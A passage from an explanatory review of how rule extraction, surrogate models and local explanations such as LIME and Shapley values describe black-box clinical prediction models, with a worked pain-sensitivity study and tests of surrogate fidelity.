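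Rules can also agree with a forest without being derived from its predictions. In a noisy simulation of digit recognition, the reference tree, trained only on the true outcomes, matched the forest's predictions better than any of the 12 methods available for that task. On the public classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for matching the forest, although it also takes its classes from the true outcomes. This is probably because the forests were often right, so rules that fit the outcomes also tended to agree with the forest. Such agreement is weak evidence that the rules match the forest for patients it misclassifies.

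The main results rank the methods by how closely they matched the forest, but do not show whether any method was close enough to use with patients. Only six of the 12 methods were available for predicting classes, and Node Harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues also did not tune the methods to each data set. They sensibly advise comparing several different methods on one's own data. For a diagnosis, inTrees, CTree and OC-CART are reasonable candidates.

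### Long rules, default rules and patients without a rule

A method can do well in such a comparison and still explain some patients' classifications poorly, sometimes because its rules are too long. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* points out that many methods reduce the number of rules but leave each rule as long as the tree path it came from, and proposes reducing both the number of rules and their length.

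But short rules do not necessarily cover many patients. For several medical data sets, Deng lists the most accurate rule that covers more than a tenth of the cases. The rules for breast tumours and diabetes both had three conditions, but the first covered 59.1% of cases and the second only 12.4%. Neither made any errors on the cases it covered. The breast tumour rule identifies benign tumours, so it cannot explain a malignant result.

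In an ordered list, the first rule a patient matches determines her class, so a full explanation includes why she did not match any earlier rule. If the first rule she matches is the fifth, the doctor has to explain why the first four did not apply to fully explain her classification.

The default rule at the end is even less informative. In Deng's game it covers 44% of the cases and combines two opposite situations, teams with both players and teams with neither. A patient classified by a default rule learns only that none of the other rules fitted. The default also brings the list's coverage to 100%, while the two real rules cover only 56%. Anyone reporting coverage should therefore leave out the default and give a separate figure for each class, since the default may cover nearly everyone in one of them.

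Patients with unusual combinations of values are the most likely to match none of the rules, because Deng's method discards rules that cover very few cases, for instance less than 1%. A tree has a leaf for every patient, but small groups may not get their own. Most of the trees that Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted had to keep at least 10% of the training cases in each leaf. With that minimum, a distinctive subgroup of 60 patients in a cohort of 1,000 would have to share a leaf with other patients, and all of them would get the most common class in that leaf.

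Without a default rule, some patients match no rule and others match several that conflict. Node Harvest averages the predictions of the rules a patient matches, and SIRUS also gives each rule a value for patients who do not match it. Both produce a result for every patient, but the doctor has to explain a weighted calculation instead of a single rule. When a patient matches no rule, it is better to say so and look for a sufficient reason in the forest.

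## A study of pain sensitivity, from forest to rules

*Interpretation of cluster structures in pain-related phenotype data using explainable artificial intelligence* (Lötsch and Malkusch, 2021) applied both local explanations and complementary rules to the same people. The review by Lötsch and colleagues uses this pain study as its example.

The data came from 82 healthy volunteers. A device on the inner forearm warmed up from 32°C by one degree per second until the volunteer reported pain, and cooled down in the same way to find the threshold for cold. The researchers repeated both tests on skin exposed to ultraviolet light (UV-B) a day earlier to make it more sensitive. They converted each threshold to a score relative to healthy people of the same sex and age, where 0 is average and a positive score means more sensitive to pain. For heat and for cold, they also subtracted the score on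 untreated skin from the score after UV-B to get the effect of the light. This gave six measures, two of which were calculated from the other four.

### What put a volunteer in a cluster

Lötsch and Malkusch condensed the six measures into two weighted sums, known as principal components. They then ran k-means on these and got clusters of 47 and 35 people, which they interpret as people with high and low sensitivity to thermal pain.

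As with the aortic injuries discussed earlier, each k-means assignment can be traced exactly. With two centres and two weighted sums, finding the nearest centre amounts to comparing a single weighted sum of the measures with one cutoff. The first sum, or component, mattered most for the clusters, and each of the four thresholds contributed between 21% and 26% of it. A volunteer's cluster therefore depended largely on roughly her average sensitivity in the four tests, which a doctor could explain in one sentence.

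Lötsch and Malkusch trained classifiers to reproduce the clusters rather than use this explanation. They began with a random forest of 1,500 trees. In each of 100 runs, they trained it on a random two-thirds of the volunteers and tested it on the rest. They also left out one measure at a time and recorded how far the balanced accuracy fell. In most runs, three measures stood out as important. The final three were heat on untreated skin, cold on untreated skin and cold after UV-B.

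Cold on untreated skin narrowly took third place. After 100 runs it had come up as often as heat after UV-B, and after 200 runs it led by 81 to 62. The forest's median balanced accuracy was 92.7% with all six measures and also with the chosen three, so these three are enough to reproduce the clusters well. Heat after UV-B is still relevant, since it contributed 20.7% of the main component. A volunteer who disputed her measurement for heat after UV-B would not find it mentioned in rules based on the three chosen measures, even though k-means had used it to assign her to a cluster.

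### Almost as accurate as the forest

Two of the readable methods, C4.5 and PART, did nearly as well as the forest. C4.5 grows a single decision tree, and PART builds a list of rules from partly grown trees. Both are complementary rule models here, trained on the cluster labels. For comparison, Lötsch and Malkusch also ran LIME on the forest and pooled the resulting conditions into one classifier. The table gives the median over the 100 runs, all with three measures, and the range covering 95% of them.

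| Method | Balanced accuracy | 95% range | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.7% | 83.3–100% | 96.9% | 91.7% |
| PART rules | 91.1% | 75.4–96.9% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| C4.5 tree | 90.6% | 76.5–96.9% | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Pooled LIME rules | 50% | 50–71.4% | 100% | 0% |

The differences among the first three are tiny. The percentages are consistent with test groups of 28 people, 16 from the larger cluster and 12 from the smaller, so one more mistake would lower the balanced accuracy by 3.1 points in the larger cluster or 4.2 in the smaller. The forest leads the C4.5 tree by 2.1 points, less than the effect of a single mistake. All the scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used all 82 volunteers to choose the three measures.

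Lötsch and Malkusch preferred C4.5 to PART because they ranked methods lower for losing accuracy when the number of measures fell from six to three. As a check, they trained every method on shuffled measures, and accuracy dropped to about 50% for all of them.

### Why the pooled LIME rules failed

For one volunteer whom the forest correctly placed in cluster 1, LIME gave these conditions:

- Heat on untreated skin above −0.523 and at most 0.103
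- Cold on untreated skin above 0.952 and at most 1.539
- Cold after UV-B above 0.578 and at most 1.501

She was about average for heat and clearly more sensitive than average to cold. For another volunteer in the same cluster, the condition on untreated cold was the same, but the heat score lay between 0.103 and 0.937 and the score for cold after UV-B between −0.235 and 0.578. The limits 0.103 and 0.578 appear in both explanations, which suggests they are edges of LIME's bins rather than thresholds from the forest. The conditions therefore record the ranges that each volunteer's values fall in. Joining the conditions with "and" also leaves out LIME's weights.

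The score was 50% because the median sensitivity was 100% and the median specificity was 0%. In a typical run, the pooled rules put all 28 test volunteers in the larger cluster, which was right for 16 and wrong for 12. The median precision, the share of correct assignments to that cluster, was 57.1%, or 16 out of 28. In some other runs, the rules put everyone in the smaller cluster.

One likely cause is that too few people matched a complete rule. If LIME divided each measure into four bins, as it usually does, there were 64 possible combinations but only 54 people in each training set. Many test volunteers would then have had a combination absent from the training set. The article does not explain how the pooled rules classified these people, or those who matched conflicting rules.

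A fair test of LIME as a local method would check whether each explanation reproduces the forest's outputs on slightly altered copies of the person it describes, and this test did not. A balanced accuracy of 50% is the level of guessing and does not mean that half the explanations were right. Lötsch and Malkusch nevertheless conclude that LIME can trace the decision for only some volunteers, perhaps fewer than half, and the review by Lötsch and colleagues repeats that LIME yields rules for only a subset of cases. The result does support Lötsch and Malkusch's narrower point that rules tailored to individuals give a poor picture of a whole cluster.

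Pooling local explanations more carefully can work much better. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, studied a method that finds sets of variables that often appear together in local explanations for the same class. It turns each set into a rule with a range for every variable, then picks a small number of rules that cover the class. If a case matches rules for different classes, the method uses the matching rule that was most accurate on the cases used to build the rules.

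Müller and colleagues applied this method to small neural networks on 14 data sets and scored the rules by F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1. With LIME as the local method, the average F1 ranged from 0.41 on an artificial data set to 0.95 on one of two breast cancer data sets. Even on that breast cancer data set, 16.9% of test patients matched rules for both classes, so a doctor could also have shown them a rule for the opposite diagnosis.

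One can also build a rule for each patient from a forest's own paths. *BowSaw* describes a method that follows the patient down the trees, counts which pairs of variables occur together on the paths, and builds a rule from the most frequent pairs. The method then selects a set of rules that together account for every patient with the disease.

Lötsch and Malkusch defend their implementation with results from a standard data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, where the pooled LIME rules reached 87.5% and the forest 96.9%. This shows that the program can work, but the task was much easier. Their selection had kept only petal width, so each rule had a single condition and a new flower would almost always match one. The rules for the pain data required three conditions to hold at once.

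### Groups with known rules

K-means had not formed the clusters with rules like those in the C4.5 tree, so there were no true rules to check the tree against. Lötsch and Malkusch therefore made new groups from the same volunteers by setting cutoffs on four of the six measures. They placed the cutoffs where a measure's distribution seemed to divide into separate subgroups. Four combinations had at least ten members each and became groups 2 to 5. The remaining 24 people formed group 1.

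Three measures again went into the classifiers, and cold on untreated skin, one of the four that defined the groups, was not among them. The best readable method was an ordinary decision tree called Rpart, with a median balanced accuracy of 93.8%. The forest reached 95.2% and the pooled LIME rules 75%. For group 3, the true rule and the tree's rule were:

| Measure | True rule | Fitted tree |
|---|---|---|
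| Heat, untreated skin | Below 0.93 | No condition |
| Cold, untreated skin | At least 0.14 | No condition |
| Cold after UV-B | From −0.18 to below 0.80 | From −0.15 to below 0.82 |
| Effect of UV-B on cold | From −0.77 to below 0.54 | From −0.81 to below 0.24 |

The limit of 0.24 is the tree's only large error. Every other cut point, in this rule and the rules for the other groups, is within 0.06 of a true one.

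Removing the condition on untreated cold from the true rules misplaced only 3 of the 82 volunteers, largely because the other conditions already guarantee it in groups 4 and 5. The score on untreated skin equals the score after UV-B minus the effect of UV-B. In these groups, the score after UV-B is at least 0.80 and the effect is below 0.54, so the score on untreated skin must be above 0.26 and always meets the condition that it be at least 0.14.

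The accuracies for the separate groups show that all three misclassified people belonged to group 1 but were placed in group 3, which has only ten true members. Almost a quarter of the 13 people who fit the shortened rule for group 3 therefore do not belong there. A doctor who quoted the overall error of 3 in 82 to one of these 13 people would greatly overstate how reliable the rule is for that person.

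This experiment is the study's best evidence that rules trained on group labels can recover the criteria behind the groups. But it suited decision trees unusually well, because the true criteria were cutoffs on single measures, like the conditions in a tree. The boundary between the k-means clusters depends on a weighted sum of the measures, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The C4.5 tree's 90.6% is therefore not evidence that k-means grouped people by such cutoffs.

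### Agreement with the clusters, not with the forest

The study does not support Lötsch and Malkusch's claim that their rules could explain to a person "the exact decisions that led to the assignment to a particular cluster". K-means made the assignments, and the forest and the C4.5 tree each learned separately to reproduce them. Every score in the study compares a method's output with the group labels, so none compares the rules with the forest.

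High accuracy limits how often the tree and the forest can disagree. The C4.5 tree's median sensitivity and specificity correspond to two mistakes among 28 people. If the forest also makes two mistakes, it and the tree agree on at least 24 of the 28 people, or 86%. But the disagreements could include both people the forest misclassifies.

The researchers could have measured the tree's fidelity to the forest on the test volunteers without collecting new data, and given a separate figure for those the forest misclassified. That separate figure would be rough, because an error rate of about 7% amounts to only around six people out of 82.

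### Four trees out of 1,500

The review by Lötsch and colleagues uses these pain measures again and takes its explanation directly from a forest. (It gives the number of volunteers as 84, not 82.) The researchers trained a forest of 1,500 trees and picked four representative ones, numbers 732, 905, 913 and 1070. Unlike the C4.5 tree, these four vote in the forest, and a doctor can follow a volunteer's path through each.

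The four trees cast 4 of the forest's 1,500 votes, and a majority requires 751. They could also split two against two, which would leave the doctor with no explanation of the result. Lötsch and colleagues are suitably cautious in presenting the trees as showing possible decision processes, but they do not report how often the four trees agree with the forest.

### Later work on the choice of measures

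More recent work by the group suggests caution in interpreting the chosen measures. In *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach*, Lötsch, Himmelspach and Kringel (2026) predicted the sex of 125 other volunteers from their pain thresholds. They added a near copy of the most informative measure, the threshold for blunt pressure. One selection method, the lasso, kept the original and rejected the copy. Logistic regression had a median balanced accuracy of 74.2% with the four measures the lasso kept, and still reached 70.8% with the eight it rejected.

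Their remedy is to test the rejected measures too. Any measure that can classify people on its own goes back into the selection, and the rest count as irrelevant only if no classifier succeeds with them. In this data set, the procedure kept both pressure measures and an electrical one, and classifiers using the other nine did no better than guessing. The 2021 study did not include this test, although heat after UV-B, which narrowly missed selection, would have been an obvious candidate.

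The newer study also shows that a readable model may not be available. With all 12 measures, logistic regression reached 75.0%, but a C5.0 decision tree, the successor to C4.5, reached only 51.0%. On a second data set, of 80 patients with psoriatic arthritis, C5.0 reached 87.5% with four selected variables. A hospital cannot assume that a type of tree that worked for one group of patients will work for another, even when both data sets concern pain.

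## Why matching predictions do not show matching reasons

A surrogate can agree with a black box on every patient in a cohort and still use a different variable. In the comparison of 12 ways to describe a random forest, a linear model matched the forest's predictions well but not its variables. The simplest cause of such a mismatch is two variables that rise and fall together.

### Variables that stand in for each other

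Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys remove from the blood, so kidney disease usually raises both. Suppose a black box flags patients as high-risk if their creatinine is high and does not use urea. In a cohort of 1,000 patients, 200 have high values of both and 800 have normal values of both. A program that fits a surrogate tree to the black box's outputs could split on either variable and reproduce every prediction. It might pick urea because that column comes first.

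| Patients | Creatinine | Urea | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in the cohort | High | High | High risk | High risk |
| 800 in the cohort | Normal | Normal | Low risk | Low risk |
| New patient | Normal | High | Low risk | High risk |

The surrogate's fidelity in the cohort is 100%, and it would stay at 100% with 10,000 more patients of the same kind. But the two models disagree about a new patient with a bleeding stomach ulcer, because digested blood has raised her urea but not her creatinine. The surrogate also gave the wrong reason for the first 200 high-risk patients, though its outputs did not reveal this. Running the black box on one of those patients' records with only the urea changed would have exposed the mistake.

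Real variables rarely match that exactly, but a weaker correlation can cause the same error. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate that uses race could closely match a model that uses only the other two. If COMPAS never used race, it could still give Black defendants harsher scores on average, but removing race from its inputs would not change those scores.

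*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, therefore measures separately whether two models give similar outputs and whether removing the same input affects them similarly. In the kidney example, the two models' outputs agree for every patient in the cohort, but removing creatinine changes only the black box's output and removing urea changes only the surrogate's.

### Many models with the same accuracy

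Correlated variables are one reason many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his definition of it as "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

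*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows how much the descriptions can differ. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 divisions of the data into training and test sets and 100 strengths of a penalty on large weights. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions and never for the weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and for the weakly penalised ones in 87.

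Researchers often average the gene rankings of many models to get a more stable list. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this, and HMGCS2 appeared in none of their lists. Of the 50 lists, 43 mixed genes from strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any single model that researcher had fitted. When she reconstructed a published workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of its cohort, the closest single model contained only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list. Such a list may usefully summarise the whole set of models, but it does not explain any one model's decision.

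Equally good models can also give different diagnoses. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on five kinds of medical images. For each combination of data set and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group of 50. The share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

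The 50% includes every case on which even one copy disagreed, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Calling the copies "indistinguishable" is also a weak claim when there are few test images. On breast ultrasound, copies of one design differed in measured accuracy by as much as 16 points. Still, the disagreements were concentrated on particular patients, whose diagnosis depended on which random numbers the developers used. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest sending those cases to an expert.

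The Rashomon effect weakens any inference from a complementary rule model to the black box. If a decision tree and a forest are equally accurate, they may be just two of many good models for that cohort. Surrogates have a similar problem, since several different trees may match a forest's predictions equally well and the software displays only one.

### Patients unlike those in the test

A fidelity score applies only to patients like those used to measure it. For example, as lactate rises above the highest value in the data, a linear surrogate's predicted risk keeps rising, while a random forest's stays flat because none of its trees has a threshold that high.

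Eshbaugh tested this with a neural network that predicts California house prices. He trained the network and its linear surrogate only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs within that range, but only 29% in the lowest tenth of incomes.

In the highest tenth, fidelity stayed at about 65%, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate, which had been clearly less accurate than the network, was now more accurate. A hospital that monitored only fidelity would not have been warned that the network had become unreliable for these cases.

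### Rare patients lost in an average

Even within the range of the data, high average agreement can hide a group of patients on whom the surrogate usually disagrees with the black box. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition, and the black box has learned to flag 50 of them. The surrogate, a small decision tree with no leaf for this condition, flags none of the 60. If it agrees with the black box on everyone else, the two agree on 95% of all patients but on only 10 of the 60 with the condition.

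| Patients | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All others | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| Whole cohort | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A doctor who knows only the 95% figure would expect the surrogate to be wrong for one patient in 20. In fact, it is wrong for five in six patients with the rare condition and for none of the others. A random test sample of 100 patients would include about six with the condition, too few for a reliable separate figure. Someone has to look for these patients deliberately, and can do so only if the records identify the condition.

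Averages hide poor accuracy in the same way. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had had a heart attack. With the cutoff set to find at least 85% of cases overall, one of the models found 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's.

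### What a faithful surrogate can leave out

The small part of a black box's behaviour that a surrogate misses may be what made the black box worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. For comparison, he trained another linear model directly on the costs.

| Model | Share of variation in costs explained |
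|---|---|
| Neural network | 87% |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 78% |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 67% |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, which most people would call high fidelity. Because it is a linear formula, it could not include the curves and combinations of variables that let the network outperform a linear model, so some loss was inevitable. But the surrogate also did 11 points worse than the linear model trained on the costs.

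In an artificial test where the outcome followed a wave, the network explained 98% of the variation and the linear surrogate explained almost none. The surrogate's fidelity was also close to zero, which would have warned people not to rely on it. The insurance surrogate's fidelity was not low, so there was no such warning. If a company chose the network for its better predictions and explained it with this surrogate, the explanation would leave out what made those predictions better.

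### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes from such failures that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, so a doctor cannot fully trust either one. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and would use a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions.

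Rudin's argument works against a surrogate read as a complete replacement for the model, but not against every statement about a black box. A sufficient reason, for example, can be exactly true of a forest without describing all of it. The 10% of cases where the surrogate and the model disagree are also less of a problem than Rudin suggests, because anyone with access to both can check whether they agree on the patient in question. The more serious problem is that they may agree for different reasons, as with creatinine and urea, and comparing outputs cannot reveal that.

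One reply to Rudin is that a summary can leave things out without misleading anyone. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely use idealisations, deliberate distortions that simplify a theory or model. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. This reply is a good defence of a surrogate that includes creatinine and merely omits ten minor variables. It does not defend a surrogate that uses urea when the model relies on creatinine, because that explanation is false.

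Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested how well common methods avoid such substitutions. They used an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up one curve per variable and some terms for pairs of variables, so they knew each variable's true importance. About four of the ten variables that LIME ranked highest were not in the model's true top ten. KernelSHAP's ranking was closer to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.63 for LIME. The test is somewhat unfair to LIME, which is designed to explain individual predictions, but people do pool its results in this way.

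### Whether readable models are less accurate

Another reply is that a readable model may be less accurate, which would harm patients. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. Her later article explains that when outcomes are partly random, as they are for most patients, a complex model tends to fit the noise and does worse on new cases. Analysts then have to use simpler models. Many of these perform about equally well, and some are likely to be readable. She accepts that neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the correct answer is usually clear from the input.

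The table compares results from recent clinical work. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Readable model | AUROC | Black box | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack, US survey | Explainable boosting machine | 0.843 | TabICL | 0.844 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV hospital data | Logistic regression | 0.886 | CatBoost | 0.903 |
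| Sepsis, eICU hospital data | Logistic regression | 0.940 | CatBoost | 0.981 |
| Malignant thickening of the womb lining | Logistic regression | 0.906 | Support vector machine | 0.897 |

The first row, from Bin Tareaf and colleagues, and the last, from *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features*, both support Rudin, though the difference in the last was not statistically significant. The boosted trees and forests in the ultrasound study scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the training data but at most 0.893 on the test data, which suggests that they had fitted noise.

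The sepsis results come from *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026). On eICU, precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, averaged about 0.58 across cutoffs for logistic regression and 0.76 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. That gap is too large to dismiss, but it may not hold for every readable model. Rudin considers linear models too simple for most medical problems, and an explainable boosting machine might close part of the gap.

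*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 clinical tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. The older methods performed about as well, which weakens the case for foundation models, but an established method is not necessarily readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking of seven readable methods across 79 classification data sets, so a hospital should try several before concluding that it needs a black box.

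For images, the evidence favours Rudin's critics. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claimed that many readable methods matched neural networks even on the hardest benchmarks. But *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes the gap as unresolved, with unreadable models typically performing better. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often drops when a network must first score named concepts, such as an irregular border, and base its diagnosis only on those scores.

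Medical imaging has some exceptions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys networks that compare an image with learned examples, and notes that several studies report matching black boxes on their own benchmarks, though with more complicated design and training. Most of the progress is in classification. None of the 27 studies on outlining organs or tumours offered explanations based on image parts or similar cases.

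A readable design does not guarantee readable reasons either. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns of information leakage, in which a concept score also carries other signals. A score labelled "irregular border" might partly record which scanner took the image, which would give the doctor a plausible but wrong reason, just as a bad surrogate would. Models for tabular data have a different limitation, since each of Bensmail's readable logistic regressions would have explained its own decisions exactly, but they would have led researchers to different genes.

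### Validation and a hidden shortcut

Some critics think a model's explanations matter less to doctors than its performance, provided its outputs are accurate enough and well validated. *To explain or not to explain?* describes this view and cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, are prominent sceptics of explaining individual decisions. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply that interpretability should have primacy alongside empirical testing, partly because existing medical negligence law fits autonomous recommendations poorly and partly because readable models make biases easier to find.

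Validation is the better guide to whether a model works, but it can miss a shortcut that is also present in the validation data. In the heart attack survey, all ten models initially reached an AUROC of about 0.89 on people left out of training. Two of the variables were a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which may follow from a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05. Another test on the same survey would probably have given the same inflated score, but anyone who read the list of variables could have spotted the problem.

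With images there is no such list to read. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It performed very well at first, but much worse on data from elsewhere. The network had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk, and gave most images from that machine a high-risk label.

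Suppose the hospital had explained the network's outputs with rules based on patients' records, such as "oxygen saturation below 90% and rapid breathing". Intensive care patients often meet both conditions, so the rules could have matched the network on most patients, and doctors would have found them medically sensible. People can make explanations misleading on purpose, but these rules would have misled doctors without anyone intending it. At a hospital that used the same machine for routine check-ups, the network might have flagged healthy people whose oxygen and breathing were normal.

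## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

A simple test would probably have exposed the misleading pneumonia rules. If the hospital had compared the rules with the network separately for each X-ray machine, it would have found patients with low oxygen saturation whom the rules flagged and the network did not. Anyone who can run a model can check much of what an explanation implies about it.

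In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the tests proposed in 362 publications into 41 kinds and noted that few have a clear threshold for a good explanation. A hospital therefore has to set its own thresholds, preferably before it sees the results. Tests that need only the model's outputs are a sensible place to start, because they take little effort and can rule out a bad explanation early.

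### Agreement on held-out patients

The simplest test is to run the model and the surrogate on patients not used to fit the surrogate, and count how often the two give the same class. This percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it can make a useless surrogate look good. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 patients as low-risk, a surrogate that classifies everyone as low-risk agrees with the model on 90% of them without using any measurements.

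Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, if each model kept its own share of high and low answers but gave them to patients at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the surrogate that always predicts "low risk", pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The table compares this surrogate with one that flags 100 patients, 50 of whom the model also flags.

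| Surrogate | Both high | Both low | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "low risk" | 0 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Flags 100 patients | 50 | 850 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

Classes also hide how far apart two predictions are, since a risk of 51% and a risk of 99% may both count as high. A finer test compares the predicted risks, often as log-odds. The log-odds of a risk *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. On this scale, the difference between 1% and 2% is 0.70, while the difference between 50% and 51% is only 0.04. This suits rare outcomes, where a doubling of a small risk can matter. If *f(x)* and *g(x)* are the log-odds from the model and the surrogate, and *f̄* is the model's average, then

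R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs exactly. A surrogate that predicts the model's average output for every patient has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

Readers comparing published figures need to check which measure each one uses. Higher is better for kappa and R², but *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average error, so lower is better. Plotting the model's predictions alongside the surrogate's can also reveal differences that a single average score would miss. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), language models' estimates of lung function clustered at particular values, while their surrogates' estimates were spread more smoothly.

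### Turning variable scores into predictions

Shapley values and LIME weights describe one patient at a time, so they do not directly predict what the model would do with the next one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a way to test them on new cases. They collected each variable's contributions to many predictions, divided the variable's values into 20 bins and averaged the contributions in each bin to get a curve for that variable. To predict the model's output for a new patient, one reads a value from each curve and adds them up.

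For example, the curves might start from an average risk of 20% and add 12 percentage points for a lactate of 3.1 and 8 for an age of 72, which gives 40%. If the model also predicts about 40%, the curves pass for this patient. Only the starting level in this calculation is fitted to the model's outputs, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

On 13 real data sets with four types of black box, the Shapley curves had an average R² of 0.80 and the LIME curves 0.54 against the black box's held-out predictions. Partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction when one variable takes the same value for everyone, scored 0.70. Selbæk and Hammer then shuffled the values within each curve, so that a low lactate might get the effect of a high one. All the scores fell below zero, which shows that the test responds to the content of an explanation. LIME's R² rose to 0.76 when they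 allowed each of its curves to be stretched or shrunk, so much of its problem was that its effects were too small.

They also compared the predictors with the true outcomes on the classification data sets:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Shapley curves | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
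| Linear model | 0.883 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, since the user keeps the accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would show. But the same figures also support Rudin, because the additive model did slightly better than any of the explanations without needing a black box, and its curves are exactly what it computes. Only the R² against the black box tests fidelity, since the additive model had a higher AUROC than every explanation without ever using the black box's outputs.

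The method also cannot reproduce a risk that rises only when lactate and age are both high, because it adds up curves. And because it averages over many patients, it tests an explanation method rather than one patient's explanation. Forests sometimes predict a risk of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite, so software that uses log-odds has to substitute a less extreme value. On one data set where 60% of predictions were this extreme, the substitution alone lowered an R² to −2.11, so Selbæk and Hammer used probabilities instead.

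### Agreement in subgroups and at this patient

A surrogate that matches the model well across the whole cohort may still match it poorly for the patients who matter most. The next step is to repeat the comparison separately for each class the model predicts, for groups such as women or patients from one ward, and for the patients the model misclassifies. Separate figures for each class would reveal a surrogate that always predicts "low risk", because it would agree with the model on 100% of the patients the model classifies as low-risk and 0% of those the model classifies as high-risk.

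To explain one patient's result, a surrogate also needs local fidelity, which is agreement with the model on cases close to that patient. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured it with R² scores. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures it as the square root of the average squared error on 50,000 artificial cases within a set distance of the patient. The measured fidelity depends heavily on which cases count as close.

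Burger demonstrated this with a score called Target-Model Skill. Let *D(g, f)* be the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's predicted probabilities, and let *r* be a simple reference, such as a prediction that is the same for everyone. Then

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the model, and 0 means the surrogate is no closer to the model than the reference is. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 locations where the network gave each class a probability of about 50%. He fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random cases around each location and tested it on 4,500 others.

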